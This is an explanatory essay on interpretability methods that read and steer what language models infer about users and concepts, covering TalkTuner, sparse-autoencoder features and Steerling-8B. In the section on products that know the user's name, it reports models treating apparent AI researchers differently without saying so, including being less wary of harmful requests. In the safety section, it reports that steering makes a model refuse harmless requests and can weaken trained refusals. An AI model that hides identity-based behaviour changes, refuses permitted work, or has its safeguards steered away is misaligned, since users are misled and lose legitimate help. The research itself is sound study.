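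Seeing the estimates also made some participants uncomfortable. They had not expected the chatbot to assess them, and they worried about privacy. An ordinary chatbot may draw the same inferences, so hiding the panel would spare people the discomfort but would not give them more privacy.

The panel creates one new risk. A probe turns a user's apparent income, otherwise spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers, into a label with a percentage, which a company can store, sell or use to set prices. Holmov and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method to profile users, and say that nobody should use its readings to make decisions about individuals. A safer product would compute the estimates only when a user opens the panel and delete them afterwards.

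### Would a sentence do the same?

A user who wants advice for a smaller budget can write "I don't have much money". The 30-question tests compared the effects of different edits with each other, so they don't show whether the control does more than such a sentence would.

For many requests, telling the chatbot in a sentence is probably better. "Keep it cheap, but I want all ten days" separates two wishes that the status control combines. A sentence also works in every chatbot, while TalkTuner's edits require access to the model's activations. But writing a sentence doesn't show users that a correction is needed, and people rarely think to correct an assumption they haven't seen.

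Stating an identity in the conversation may also fail to replace the model's estimate of the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this with artificial conversations containing details stereotypically associated with a demographic group. In some conversations, the user also stated their identity. The researchers read the models' estimates after the introduction and after one, three and six more rounds. For several groups, the stereotyped estimate persisted even when the user had stated a different identity. Steering the activations with a probe moved the estimate towards the stated identity.

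This is the best evidence so far that an internal control can do something a sentence doesn't. Its weakness is that the conversations were artificial. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on similar material, in which a short cue about the user came before an unrelated task. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to predict the model's own estimate of the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on artificial ones. In the two other models tested, the probes trained on cues also did much worse on natural conversations.

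The result suggests that stating an attribute can affect the model's activations differently from letting the model infer it. It doesn't show which leads to better advice. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people the same tasks and compare a typed sentence with an edited estimate, which none of these studies did.

*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) steers by users' preferences rather than demographic attributes. It tests four chatbot interfaces built around Gemma-2-9B in an exploratory user study. In one, users choose between sample responses before the conversation starts, and the program sets the steering strength from their choices. Another adjusts the strength based on the preferences and sentiment in the user's latest message. The steered answers matched the participants' stated preferences.

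A control for preferences would suit the traveller better than one for status, because the traveller could ask for a cheap trip without claiming to be poor. But the preference control would not reveal that the chatbot had estimated the traveller's income.

### Reading and writing with one vector

TalkTuner needed separate probes for reading and editing the chatbot's picture of the user, because the directions that worked best for reading were not the best for editing. Holmov and colleagues train a single representation for both purposes. They also avoid invented users, taking about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Another 31,000 texts are prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

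Real conversations rarely come with facts about the user, so the researchers use the model's own answers as labels. After each conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability of every option. They vary the wording and rotate the options, because the order can affect the answers. The labels therefore represent what the model infers about the user, whether or not it is true. Training then works as follows:

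1. One copy of the model receives the conversation. The researchers take its activations h at the last word and multiply them by a matrix A to get v = Ah, a list of only 128 numbers.
2. Another copy receives a question about the user but not the conversation. The researchers add Bv to its activations, where B is a second matrix.
3. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the labels. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

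The second copy never receives the conversation, so all information about the user has to pass through v. Training selects for information that the model can use when someone writes it back into v.

To change an attribute, the researchers compute a steering vector from the values of v, for example from "male" to "female", and add it through B. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answer about the user to the chosen value in 78% of tests. The same procedure on the original activations succeeded in 21%, and a random direction in 13%. The advantage over the original activations was smaller on the other two models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each result uses the steering strength that worked best for that method.

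The edits were not very precise. When Holmov and colleagues changed one of their 13 attributes in Llama, the model's answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time. A user who lowers an income estimate might also change the chatbot's estimate of their education or politics. A panel that showed all the attributes would at least let users see these side effects and decide whether to correct them.

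The success rates measure answers to questions about the user, not advice. The paper gives a few examples of the effect on ordinary requests, including a changed film recommendation, but doesn't measure how often such changes help. It also reports that editing the model's estimate of a user's intentions affects whether the model refuses requests, so designers can't safely let users set every attribute.

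### From a fixed panel to questions

The original TalkTuner study covered only one model. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports directions corresponding to inferences about the user in several open-weight chatbots, whose parameters anyone can download. Holmov and colleagues found that the representations were partly compatible between models. After they rotated one model's user vectors to fit another model, the second model's estimate changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

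A fixed panel covers only the attributes its designers chose. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), from the research organization Transluce, describes a more flexible way to read a model's assumptions. An encoder turns the model's activations into a list of concepts, and a second model uses this list to answer questions about the first model's assumptions. The training dialogues cover user attributes such as employment and marital status. To reduce wrong labels, their creators kept only dialogues in which the model's answers to several questions revealed the same assumption.

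The researchers trained the reader on 78 attributes and held out age and gender to test whether it could handle attributes it had not been trained on. A user could ask such a tool "Does the chatbot assume I have children?" even if no one had planned a "children" setting. But the answer would come from another language model, which can make its own mistakes. Reading an assumption this way also doesn't give the user a control for changing it.

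### Products that know the user's name

Some products give the model the user's identity, so it doesn't have to be inferred. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the user's email address into the model's context, according to *user awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. Models can also identify some authors from their writing style.

The researchers found that several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher or to work for certain AI organizations. The models may report less confidence about their own behaviour, be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, or reason more often before answering. The effects vary by model and by individual. Holmov and colleagues, who cite the study, say the models rarely mention recognizing the user.

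A user of such a product could therefore read the whole conversation without learning that their name had affected it. If the email address were removed, the model could still base its estimate on the user's writing style. A panel like TalkTuner's could show what the model still infers, but building one requires access to the model's activations, which only the company that runs a closed model has.

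## Features found inside finished models and turned up or down

TalkTuner's designers chose four attributes in advance and trained probes to find them in a chatbot. Researchers can also start from a network's own parts, find out what each one responds to, and test which ones work as controls. They did this first with image generators, where a control's effect is visible in the picture.

### Matching units to objects

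In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Each network had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms, without being told which objects the photographs contained. The layer they studied most has 512 units. Each unit produces a coarse grid of values, with one value for each area of the picture.

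To find out what a unit responds to, GAN Dissection enlarged the unit's grid of values to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where the value exceeded a threshold. A separate network, trained to recognize objects, marked the pixels that showed a given object, such as trees. The match between unit and object is the number of pixels marked both times divided by the number marked at least once. If the unit's marks cover 40 pixels, the trees cover 50 and 30 of those pixels overlap, the match is 30/60, or 0.5. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables at 0.34, and the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

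The researchers compared these automatic names with human labels. For 201 of the 512 units in a living-room generator, at least half of the human labels were the same word. The automatic method gave high-confidence names to 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the names.

In one disagreement, people labeled a unit "sofa" and the program labeled it "ceiling". The people looked only at the 20 pictures that activated the unit most strongly. The program used 1,000 pictures, and in many of them the unit activated on a ceiling. A name based on the strongest examples can therefore misdescribe what a unit usually does.

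### Switching objects off and on

A unit that is active where trees appear may not cause the network to draw them, so Bau and colleagues forced units off (to zero) and on (to a fixed value) and measured the difference in how much of the image the trees covered. If trees cover 30% of the pixels with a set of units on and 5% with it off, the effect of the set is 25 percentage points.

Objects usually depend on several units together, and there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512. So the researchers gave every unit a setting between 0 and 1, used a program to adjust all the settings at once to increase the effect, and penalized large settings to keep the set small. They then selected the units with the highest settings.

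In images of conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Switching off 20 units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the training photographs always or nearly always show it in that type of room, as they do chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms.

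Adding objects also depended on the surroundings. When the researchers switched on 20 door units at one spot in a picture of a church, a door could appear if the spot was on a building, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork. The door's size, material and orientation suited the wall. The same edit produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The units were on there too, but later layers suppressed the signal, and the researchers could not explain how.

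The image editor GANPaint gives users controls of this kind for adding or removing an object in a chosen part of a picture. The network fills in details such as perspective, so the user can add a door without drawing it. But users can't put a door in the sky this way, however high they set the variable.

The same technique can repair a generator. It took about ten minutes to look through the 512 units by eye and pick out 20 that caused visible flaws. Switching those units off reduced the usual measure of distance from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. Once someone has found the faulty units, the edit needs no user input.

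### A dictionary of features

Single units are less useful in a language model, where one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, the same tool that De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts in image classifiers. Its encoder turns the model's activations a into a much longer list of features h, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

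h_i = max(0, e_i · a + b_i)

â = d_0 + Σ_i h_i · d_i

Here e_i and b_i are the encoder's parameters for feature i, d_i is the feature's direction in activation space, and d_0 is a constant. As in the image classifiers, only a few features are above zero at a time.

A feature becomes a control when researchers clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen level t. The edited activations are

a′ = a + (t − h_i) · d_i

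Suppose the activations are (2, 1), and the feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 0.5. Clamping the value to 5.5 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), so the later layers receive (5, 5). The clamp doesn't change the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It applies at every word, including words unrelated to the concept.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and extracted millions of features. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up.

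Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how a chatbot behaved when its Golden Gate Bridge feature was turned up. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

The demonstration showed that the feature strongly affected the output. But users could only choose whether to talk to this version, because Anthropic had picked the feature and set its strength. A feature that intrudes on every answer is also a poor example of a useful control.

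### The range in which steering works

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether milder settings were useful. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers added each feature's direction to the activations with steering factors from −20 to 20, and had the model answer multiple-choice questions.

Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

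Within the range, steering changed the answers, but often in ways one would not expect from the feature's name. The table shows how each result changed when the factor rose from −5 to 5. The percentages for the answers on abortion and immigration appear to be percentage points.

| Feature | Result measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | up 13% |
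| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
| Immigration feature | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

A user who turned up "gender bias awareness" to get fairer answers would have got more biased ones, at least by this measure. The feature got its name from a program that summarized the texts in which it was active. Those texts discuss gender bias, but that doesn't determine whether strengthening the feature makes the model avoid bias or express it.

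The pro-life feature changed the answers on immigration more than the immigration feature did. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated. Overlapping directions would have this effect. If two directions of length 1 have an overlap (dot product) of 0.4, adding 5 along one also moves the activations by 2 along the other. In related work, Anthropic found that the features nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included those for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and *Vertigo*, a film set in San Francisco. Features that are close together may be hard to turn up separately.

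Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%, and the neutrality feature may have made the model slightly less accurate on the bias questions.

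These measurements are fairly rough. The researchers estimated each probability from only ten answers per question, and they steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered. Some of the side effects might disappear if they steered only the answer. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence of how a steered model would behave in a long conversation.

### Steering compared with asking

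In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that prompts changed answers on abortion and immigration about as effectively as feature steering, with similar side effects.

AxBench, a larger comparison published as a benchmark in 2025, tests whether a method can push a language model's output towards a given concept and whether it can detect that concept in the model's activations. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, simple methods such as subtracting average activations did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

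Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result understates how well autoencoder features can steer a model. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, steering with them worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of additional parameters. The features may therefore have been better controls than AxBench suggested, and the main weakness may have been how they were selected. They also report that their selected features often had the effects their labels described, even when the selection used only the parts of their method concerned with interpretation.

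They acknowledge that their result is only a partial rebuttal. Fine-tuning came second to prompting in the original comparison, so nearly matching LoRA fine-tuning doesn't show that steering with a feature works better than prompting. The method also needs labelled examples, and avoiding labels was one of the attractions of sparse autoencoders.

Prompting also lets users give more precise instructions. They can write "mention the bridge once, in the last paragraph", but turning up a feature throughout an answer gives them no way to specify a single mention. The case for internal steering is stronger where prompting fails, as it did when chatbots kept a stereotyped estimate of a user's identity even after the user had stated a different one.

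### Starting from the concept

Another way to get a control is to name a concept first and search for its direction. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin took this approach in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They steered 512 concepts in large open models. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the five classes:

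- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons
- kinds of expert, such as a medievalist or a social influencer
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- favourite places, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace

To find a direction for "conspiracy theorist", the researchers collected activations from 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Strengthening that direction made a model describe the origins of the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

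An earlier version of the study, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, explains how the search works. In each layer, it trains a predictor of the concept and looks for the direction that most influences the prediction:

1. The predictor compares a prompt's activations with those of the labelled examples and gives more weight to nearby ones.
2. For every example, the program computes the gradient g, which shows how the prediction responds to small changes in each activation.
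3. It averages the matrices g·gᵀ over all examples to get a matrix M. Directions with a strong influence on the prediction stand out in M.
4. The program uses M to measure distance in a new predictor, so that differences along influential directions count more, and repeats the process several times.

The final direction c is the strongest one in M (its top eigenvector). Suppose there are only two activations, and the gradients for two examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging their matrices gives

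M = [9 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The strongest direction is (1, 0), so the control acts on the first activation alone. To steer, the researchers add ε·c to the activations at every word, using a separate direction c for each layer and a chosen strength ε.

This is one of several ways to find a direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists four simpler methods, including the difference between averages described in the first section. Beaglehole and colleagues report that earlier methods based on contrasting examples failed for some of their concepts. They also combined concepts by adding directions, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

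The directions can both strengthen a concept and detect it. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and made-up answers, a detector that combined the layers of Llama-3.1-8B was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when asked to judge. However, only the detector had been trained on the task. A version that used ordinary logistic regression reached 93.5%, so the more elaborate method added little here. On another collection, FAVA, the detector's lead over GPT-4o (68.4% against 66.9%) was within the margin of error.

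According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The method worked in English, Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Steering also made a model better at translating code from Python to C++.

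Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can bring out concepts in ways that prompting can't. That may be true of some of the 512 concepts, but the AxBench results are a reason to try a one-sentence prompt first, such as a request for a boastful answer.

### Choosing a feature and a strength

A concept direction starts from a concept the user specifies, whereas users of a sparse autoencoder have to find the right feature in a ready-made list. That list is too long to read, since a million labels would take more than eleven days at one per second. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended at most 32 concepts for explaining an image classifier, so users would need a search function or a short menu selected by a designer.

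Even a good search may return several similar features. Willison's post, also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes three related to flattery: "sycophantic praise" (1M/847723), "sarcastic praise" (34M/19415708) and an empathetic "yeah, me too" (34M/19922975). Someone who wants a chatbot to flatter less would probably pick the first, but can't tell from the label whether the feature also affects ordinary politeness.

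The labels have the same weakness as the name "sofa" in the living-room generator. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active. Clamping such a feature to a high level may produce the effect its name suggests, but a small adjustment, which users are more likely to want, may do something else.

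The strength is also hard to interpret because it has no natural unit. TalkTuner added 8 along its directions, Anthropic's useful range ended at 5, and Beaglehole and colleagues chose a different ε for each concept and model. These numbers aren't comparable, because adding 5 drastically changes an activation vector of magnitude 10 but barely changes one of magnitude 500.

Researchers usually choose the steering strength by trial and error. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained a steering vector for each of eight kinds of social bias and chose the best strength using separate validation examples. A user in a conversation has no such examples and has to judge the strength from one or two answers.

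A designer could do the testing beforehand and offer a slider running from "off" to the highest setting that leaves the model's abilities intact. Anthropic's finding that 29 features shared a range suggests one scale could serve many features of the same model. The slider would still push the activations by the same amount for every input, even when the concept was already strong. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) instead base their edits on how far the activations already point along the gender direction, which they measure with a projection. They report that this steers predictions precisely and reduces gender bias.

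### Safety uses and safety risks

Developers could help make a model safer by monitoring its features for signs of false statements, turning down a source of bias, or switching off units that produce faults. Anthropic writes that it can also adjust features related to dangerous code, criminal activity and deception.

Strengthening a safeguard can make a model worse at other tasks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. The steered model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

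The *Science* study found that the same kinds of control can also weaken the refusals that developers have trained into a model. A company that offers its users feature controls therefore has to choose which ones to include. It can't rely on the labels alone, because a feature with a safe-sounding label, such as "gender bias awareness", can have unwanted effects.

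## A language model trained with a concept layer

To steer a finished model with a sparse autoencoder, users have to search for a suitable feature and trust its label. Developers can avoid the search by choosing the concepts first and training the model to use them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model of this kind, with 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts. Most of the technical detail comes from the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), published in June. The company ran the tests itself, but it released the model's parameters and code in February, so other researchers can check the results.

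In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues had already combined language models with named concepts for narrower tasks. According to Guide Labs, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for a few collections of texts, such as film and business reviews. For news articles, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. A general language model, by contrast, needs concepts for nearly everything people write about.

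### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. A language model from the company Mistral tags a sample of 44 million passages, each with 10 to 15 short phrases. Most passages have around 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This produces 14 million different tags.
2. Atlas groups tags with similar meanings and discards incoherent groups. The Mistral model names the remaining groups, and Atlas merges near-duplicates. About 33,600 topics remain, such as "tenant-landlord legal relations". Guide Labs adds just over a hundred labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters related to alignment, for a total of 33,732 concepts.
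3. A smaller network learns from 2.3 million of the tagged passages which concepts apply to a text, then labels all 11 billion passages of the training text.

The labels are imperfect. A language model rated the relevance of the smaller network's labels at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 for the concepts assigned in the earlier stages. Each label also applies to a whole passage, so it doesn't show which words express the concept. A passage may also contain concepts it isn't labeled with.

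Guide Labs also tested whether people could recognize the concepts. Nine people saw lists of words typical of a concept, without its name. In 55% of responses, they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent. In another test, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of different concepts with similar labels 2.72. Atlas therefore named groups of words at least as well as people did, but some of the groups didn't make much sense.

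### The sum behind each token

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. For each position, the transformer computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model feeds this state into a final layer that scores every token in the vocabulary, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to appear.

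Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before this final step. A small network estimates from h the probability k_i that each known concept is present. Each known concept also has a direction K_i, a list of numbers learned in training. There are 101,196 unknown concepts as well, which have values u_j and directions U_j but no labels. The model rebuilds the hidden state as

h̄ = Σ_i k_i K_i + Σ_j u_j U_j + ε

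where the residual ε is the part of h that the concepts fail to reproduce. If W_y is the final layer's list of weights for token y, the token's score is

ℓ_y = Σ_i k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ_j u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

The score is therefore a plain sum, and each concept's share can be calculated exactly. In the finished model, the sum for each token includes only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

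Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back, and the model is about to choose between "attorney" and "friend" as the next word. The table shows an invented score for "attorney".

| Part of the hidden state | Value | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord legal relations | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Personal finance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unknown concepts | | | 0.6 |
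| Residual | | | 0.3 |

The total score for "attorney" is 2.9. If "friend" has a score of 1.9 and these are the only two candidate tokens, "attorney" has a probability of σ(2.9 − 1.9), or 73%. A user who suppresses the legal concept sets its value to 0, which lowers the score for "attorney" by 1.8, to 1.1. If the concept had no effect on "friend", the probability of "attorney" falls to 31%. The user could have read the drop of 1.8 from the table before making the edit.

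The residual has to keep its old value during the edit. If the program recalculated it as h minus the concepts, the residual would grow by the amount the user had removed, and the score would return to 2.9.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates suppression on a similar request. Without an edit, Steerling-8B advises the tenant to take legal action and consult an attorney. Suppressing the tenant-landlord concept is meant to stop the model from mentioning the subject, even though this tenant needs to hear about it.

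Removing a concept can also raise the scores of unrelated tokens, because subtracting the concept undoes its negative contributions to their scores. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" rose. The method in the June report therefore subtracts only a concept's positive contributions to the scores. It also pushes the transformer's activations away from the concept in earlier layers.

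### Four losses and a substitution

The formula for the score would still hold if every concept contributed nothing and the residual did all the work. Guide Labs trains the model with four losses, added with equal weights, to prevent this and other failures:

- The language-modelling loss penalizes wrong predictions of hidden tokens. The model makes these predictions from the rebuilt state h̄, so it has to learn to write fluently with the concept layer in place.
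- The concept loss compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. Without it, the units in the concept layer would have no reason to match their names.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the true known concepts leave out. It keeps the residual from taking over the prediction.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts. Without it, an unknown concept could duplicate "tenant-landlord legal relations", and suppressing the named concept would leave the copy active.

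The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to whole passages. If k_t is the concept's estimated probability at token t, the probability that it appears somewhere in the passage is

P = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

For a passage of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.68. A high probability on one token is enough to match the label, so the model can learn where in the passage the concept belongs.

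During training, the program also sometimes replaces the model's concept estimates with the true labels. Early estimates are unreliable, so a model that learned to write from them would learn from noise. True labels also rule out leakage, which the language-modelling loss could cause in the estimates.

True labels are not available when a model is in use, so a model trained only with them would be unprepared. Guide Labs therefore lowered the share of substitutions from 100% to 50% during the main training run and to zero during a shorter second run. In a smaller test model, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens its direction made more likely. The average rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when substitutions ended early, but rose to about 3.7 when they were kept at 50%.

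Steerling-8B scored 3.77. This rating covers the directions K_i but not the values k_i, where leakage would occur. By the end of the second run, the model relied entirely on its own values, so the substitution no longer protected against leakage.

The independence loss also worked less well than planned. It rose sharply in the last third of the main run, as the known and unknown concepts increasingly overlapped. Guide Labs attributes this to training on text with too many blanks and to the declining use of true labels. The loss fell by 19% after changes to the second run. It measures only linear correlation, so an unknown concept could still duplicate a known one in a nonlinear way.

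### What the sum leaves unexplained

The sum shows exactly how the concept values produce a score, but the model computes those values after 32 transformer layers have processed the text. A user can see that "tenant-landlord legal relations" added 1.8 to the score for "attorney", but not why the model gave the concept a value of 0.9.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a method for measuring how much a word in the prompt affects a concept's value. The method gradually changes the word from a blank to the actual word and adds up the effect on the value. It can show that the word "landlord" raised the value, but not how the layers between the word and the concept worked. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

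The concept layer comes after all the transformer layers, so overwriting a concept changes which token the model chooses but not the processing that led to that choice. The edit can influence later processing only through the tokens the model writes. If a user sets "tenant-landlord legal relations" to zero, the transformer layers still process the prompt's mention of a landlord.

The unknown concepts and the residual are side channels. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to tokens comes from the concept layer, and the June report gives 87.6%. Both figures combine known (named) and unknown concepts, so they don't show how much comes from the known concepts alone. The June report's measure also doesn't account for contributions that cancel. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept layer's share is 10/11, or 91%,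 although the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

Ismail and colleagues had described a version without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. The June report explains why Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B. In tests with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, training without it raised the prediction loss throughout. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it.

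Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tasks. A network may need the residual more while it is learning than afterwards, and Guide Labs encouraged this by randomly dropping the residual during training. The unknown concepts remained in both tests, so neither measures how well the model could write using only named concepts.

### Steering towards a concept

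To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the activations in several transformer layers, well before the concept layer. This works like a steering vector, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters, so it doesn't have to be estimated after training. Later layers can respond to the change, but the simple sum no longer predicts its full effect on the output.

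The program sets the strength separately for each concept. If e_c is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, the strength is

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

where τ is the largest direct increase in any token's score that the designer wants. Suppose τ is 4. A direction that raises its most affected token by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 8, and one that raises it by 2 gets a strength of 2. The same setting on a slider would then mean roughly the same thing for both concepts, although the formula leaves out the response of the layers in between.

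Nguyen tested steering with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A Mistral model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test didn't compare steering with naming the concept in the prompt.

Guide Labs included that comparison in the June report, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a Mistral model again judged the results. For the prompting condition, the researchers put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either one is low.

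| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second run, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steered texts expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted texts but were worse in quality. Prompting therefore had the better combined score, as it did in AxBench. After the second training run, steering scored nearly as well as prompting had, but Guide Labs gives no prompting score for the improved model, which might have responded better to prompts too. The model in these tests also wasn't trained to follow instructions, which probably put prompting at a disadvantage.

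The combined scores hide some failures because they use averages over all the texts. If one text scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scored the reverse, both averages and the combined score would be 1, although neither text would be useful. When Guide Labs computed the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the improved model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148.

The judge was the same Mistral model that had tagged the sample passages and named the concepts, so it may identify a concept as it had defined it more readily than a user would. During the construction of Atlas, however, people rated the same labels about 0.4 points higher than the model did on the five-point scale, which is some evidence against such a bias.

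After the main run, steering had no effect on some concepts, including roughly a third of the less frequent ones, which never became active in the concept layer at any strength. Guide Labs concluded that training had never included steering, so the second run added four short phases of training with steering, on text with labels for individual tokens. One loss rewarded the model for activating the injected concept, and another for giving more probability to tokens typical of that concept.

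In a smaller trial of the practice phases, the combined score was 1.189 with them and 1.088 without, and general abilities hardly changed. As with the image classifiers that practised corrections, this training makes the control work better, but it also makes a response to steering weaker evidence that the model relied on the concept beforehand.

### Whether the named concepts drive the output

Training on labels could produce concepts that match their labels but don't affect the model's predictions. The concept loss trains the model to recognize topics, and the language-modelling loss trains it to predict tokens. A network could learn these tasks separately, with known concepts activating on the right passages while the unknown concepts and the residual determined the next token. Steerling-8B distinguishes passages with and without a known concept with an AUC of 0.962, but it could do so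 even if the known concepts had no effect on its predictions.

The best reply is that the concepts' contributions are part of the calculation and can be checked. An unused concept would add almost nothing to any score, and this would be visible in the sum. The concepts' directions also tend to favour tokens that fit their names, although no loss in the main run directly required this. This match was already rated 3.73 out of 5 before the model was trained on steering, when steering already worked for many concepts.

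This shows that the named concepts have some effect. It is less clear how many of the model's decisions they represent, because most of the concepts are topics. For example, "Tenant-landlord legal relations" makes words such as "attorney" and "lease" more likely. A user may care more about whether the model advises going to court or settling with the landlord, and both answers need the same vocabulary. The model could still make that choice in the transformer layers or through the side channels.

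In one of Nguyen's demonstrations, the prompt "Things to know before you start" produced a software installation guide until a concept was added, which changed the subject of the text. Steerling-8B lets users control what a text is about, much as the summarizer's tags let them choose which sentences to use. Its tone labels extend this control somewhat beyond subject matter, but there are only about 80 of them.

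A stronger test of the labels would be to train the same model with the concept names shuffled. Random words worked almost as well as real concepts in De Santis and colleagues' image classifier when it could use ten or more per prediction, and Steerling-8B can use 32 known concepts for a single token. If shuffled labels produced similar prediction losses and contribution shares, those figures would be little evidence of the names' value.

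### The cost in accuracy

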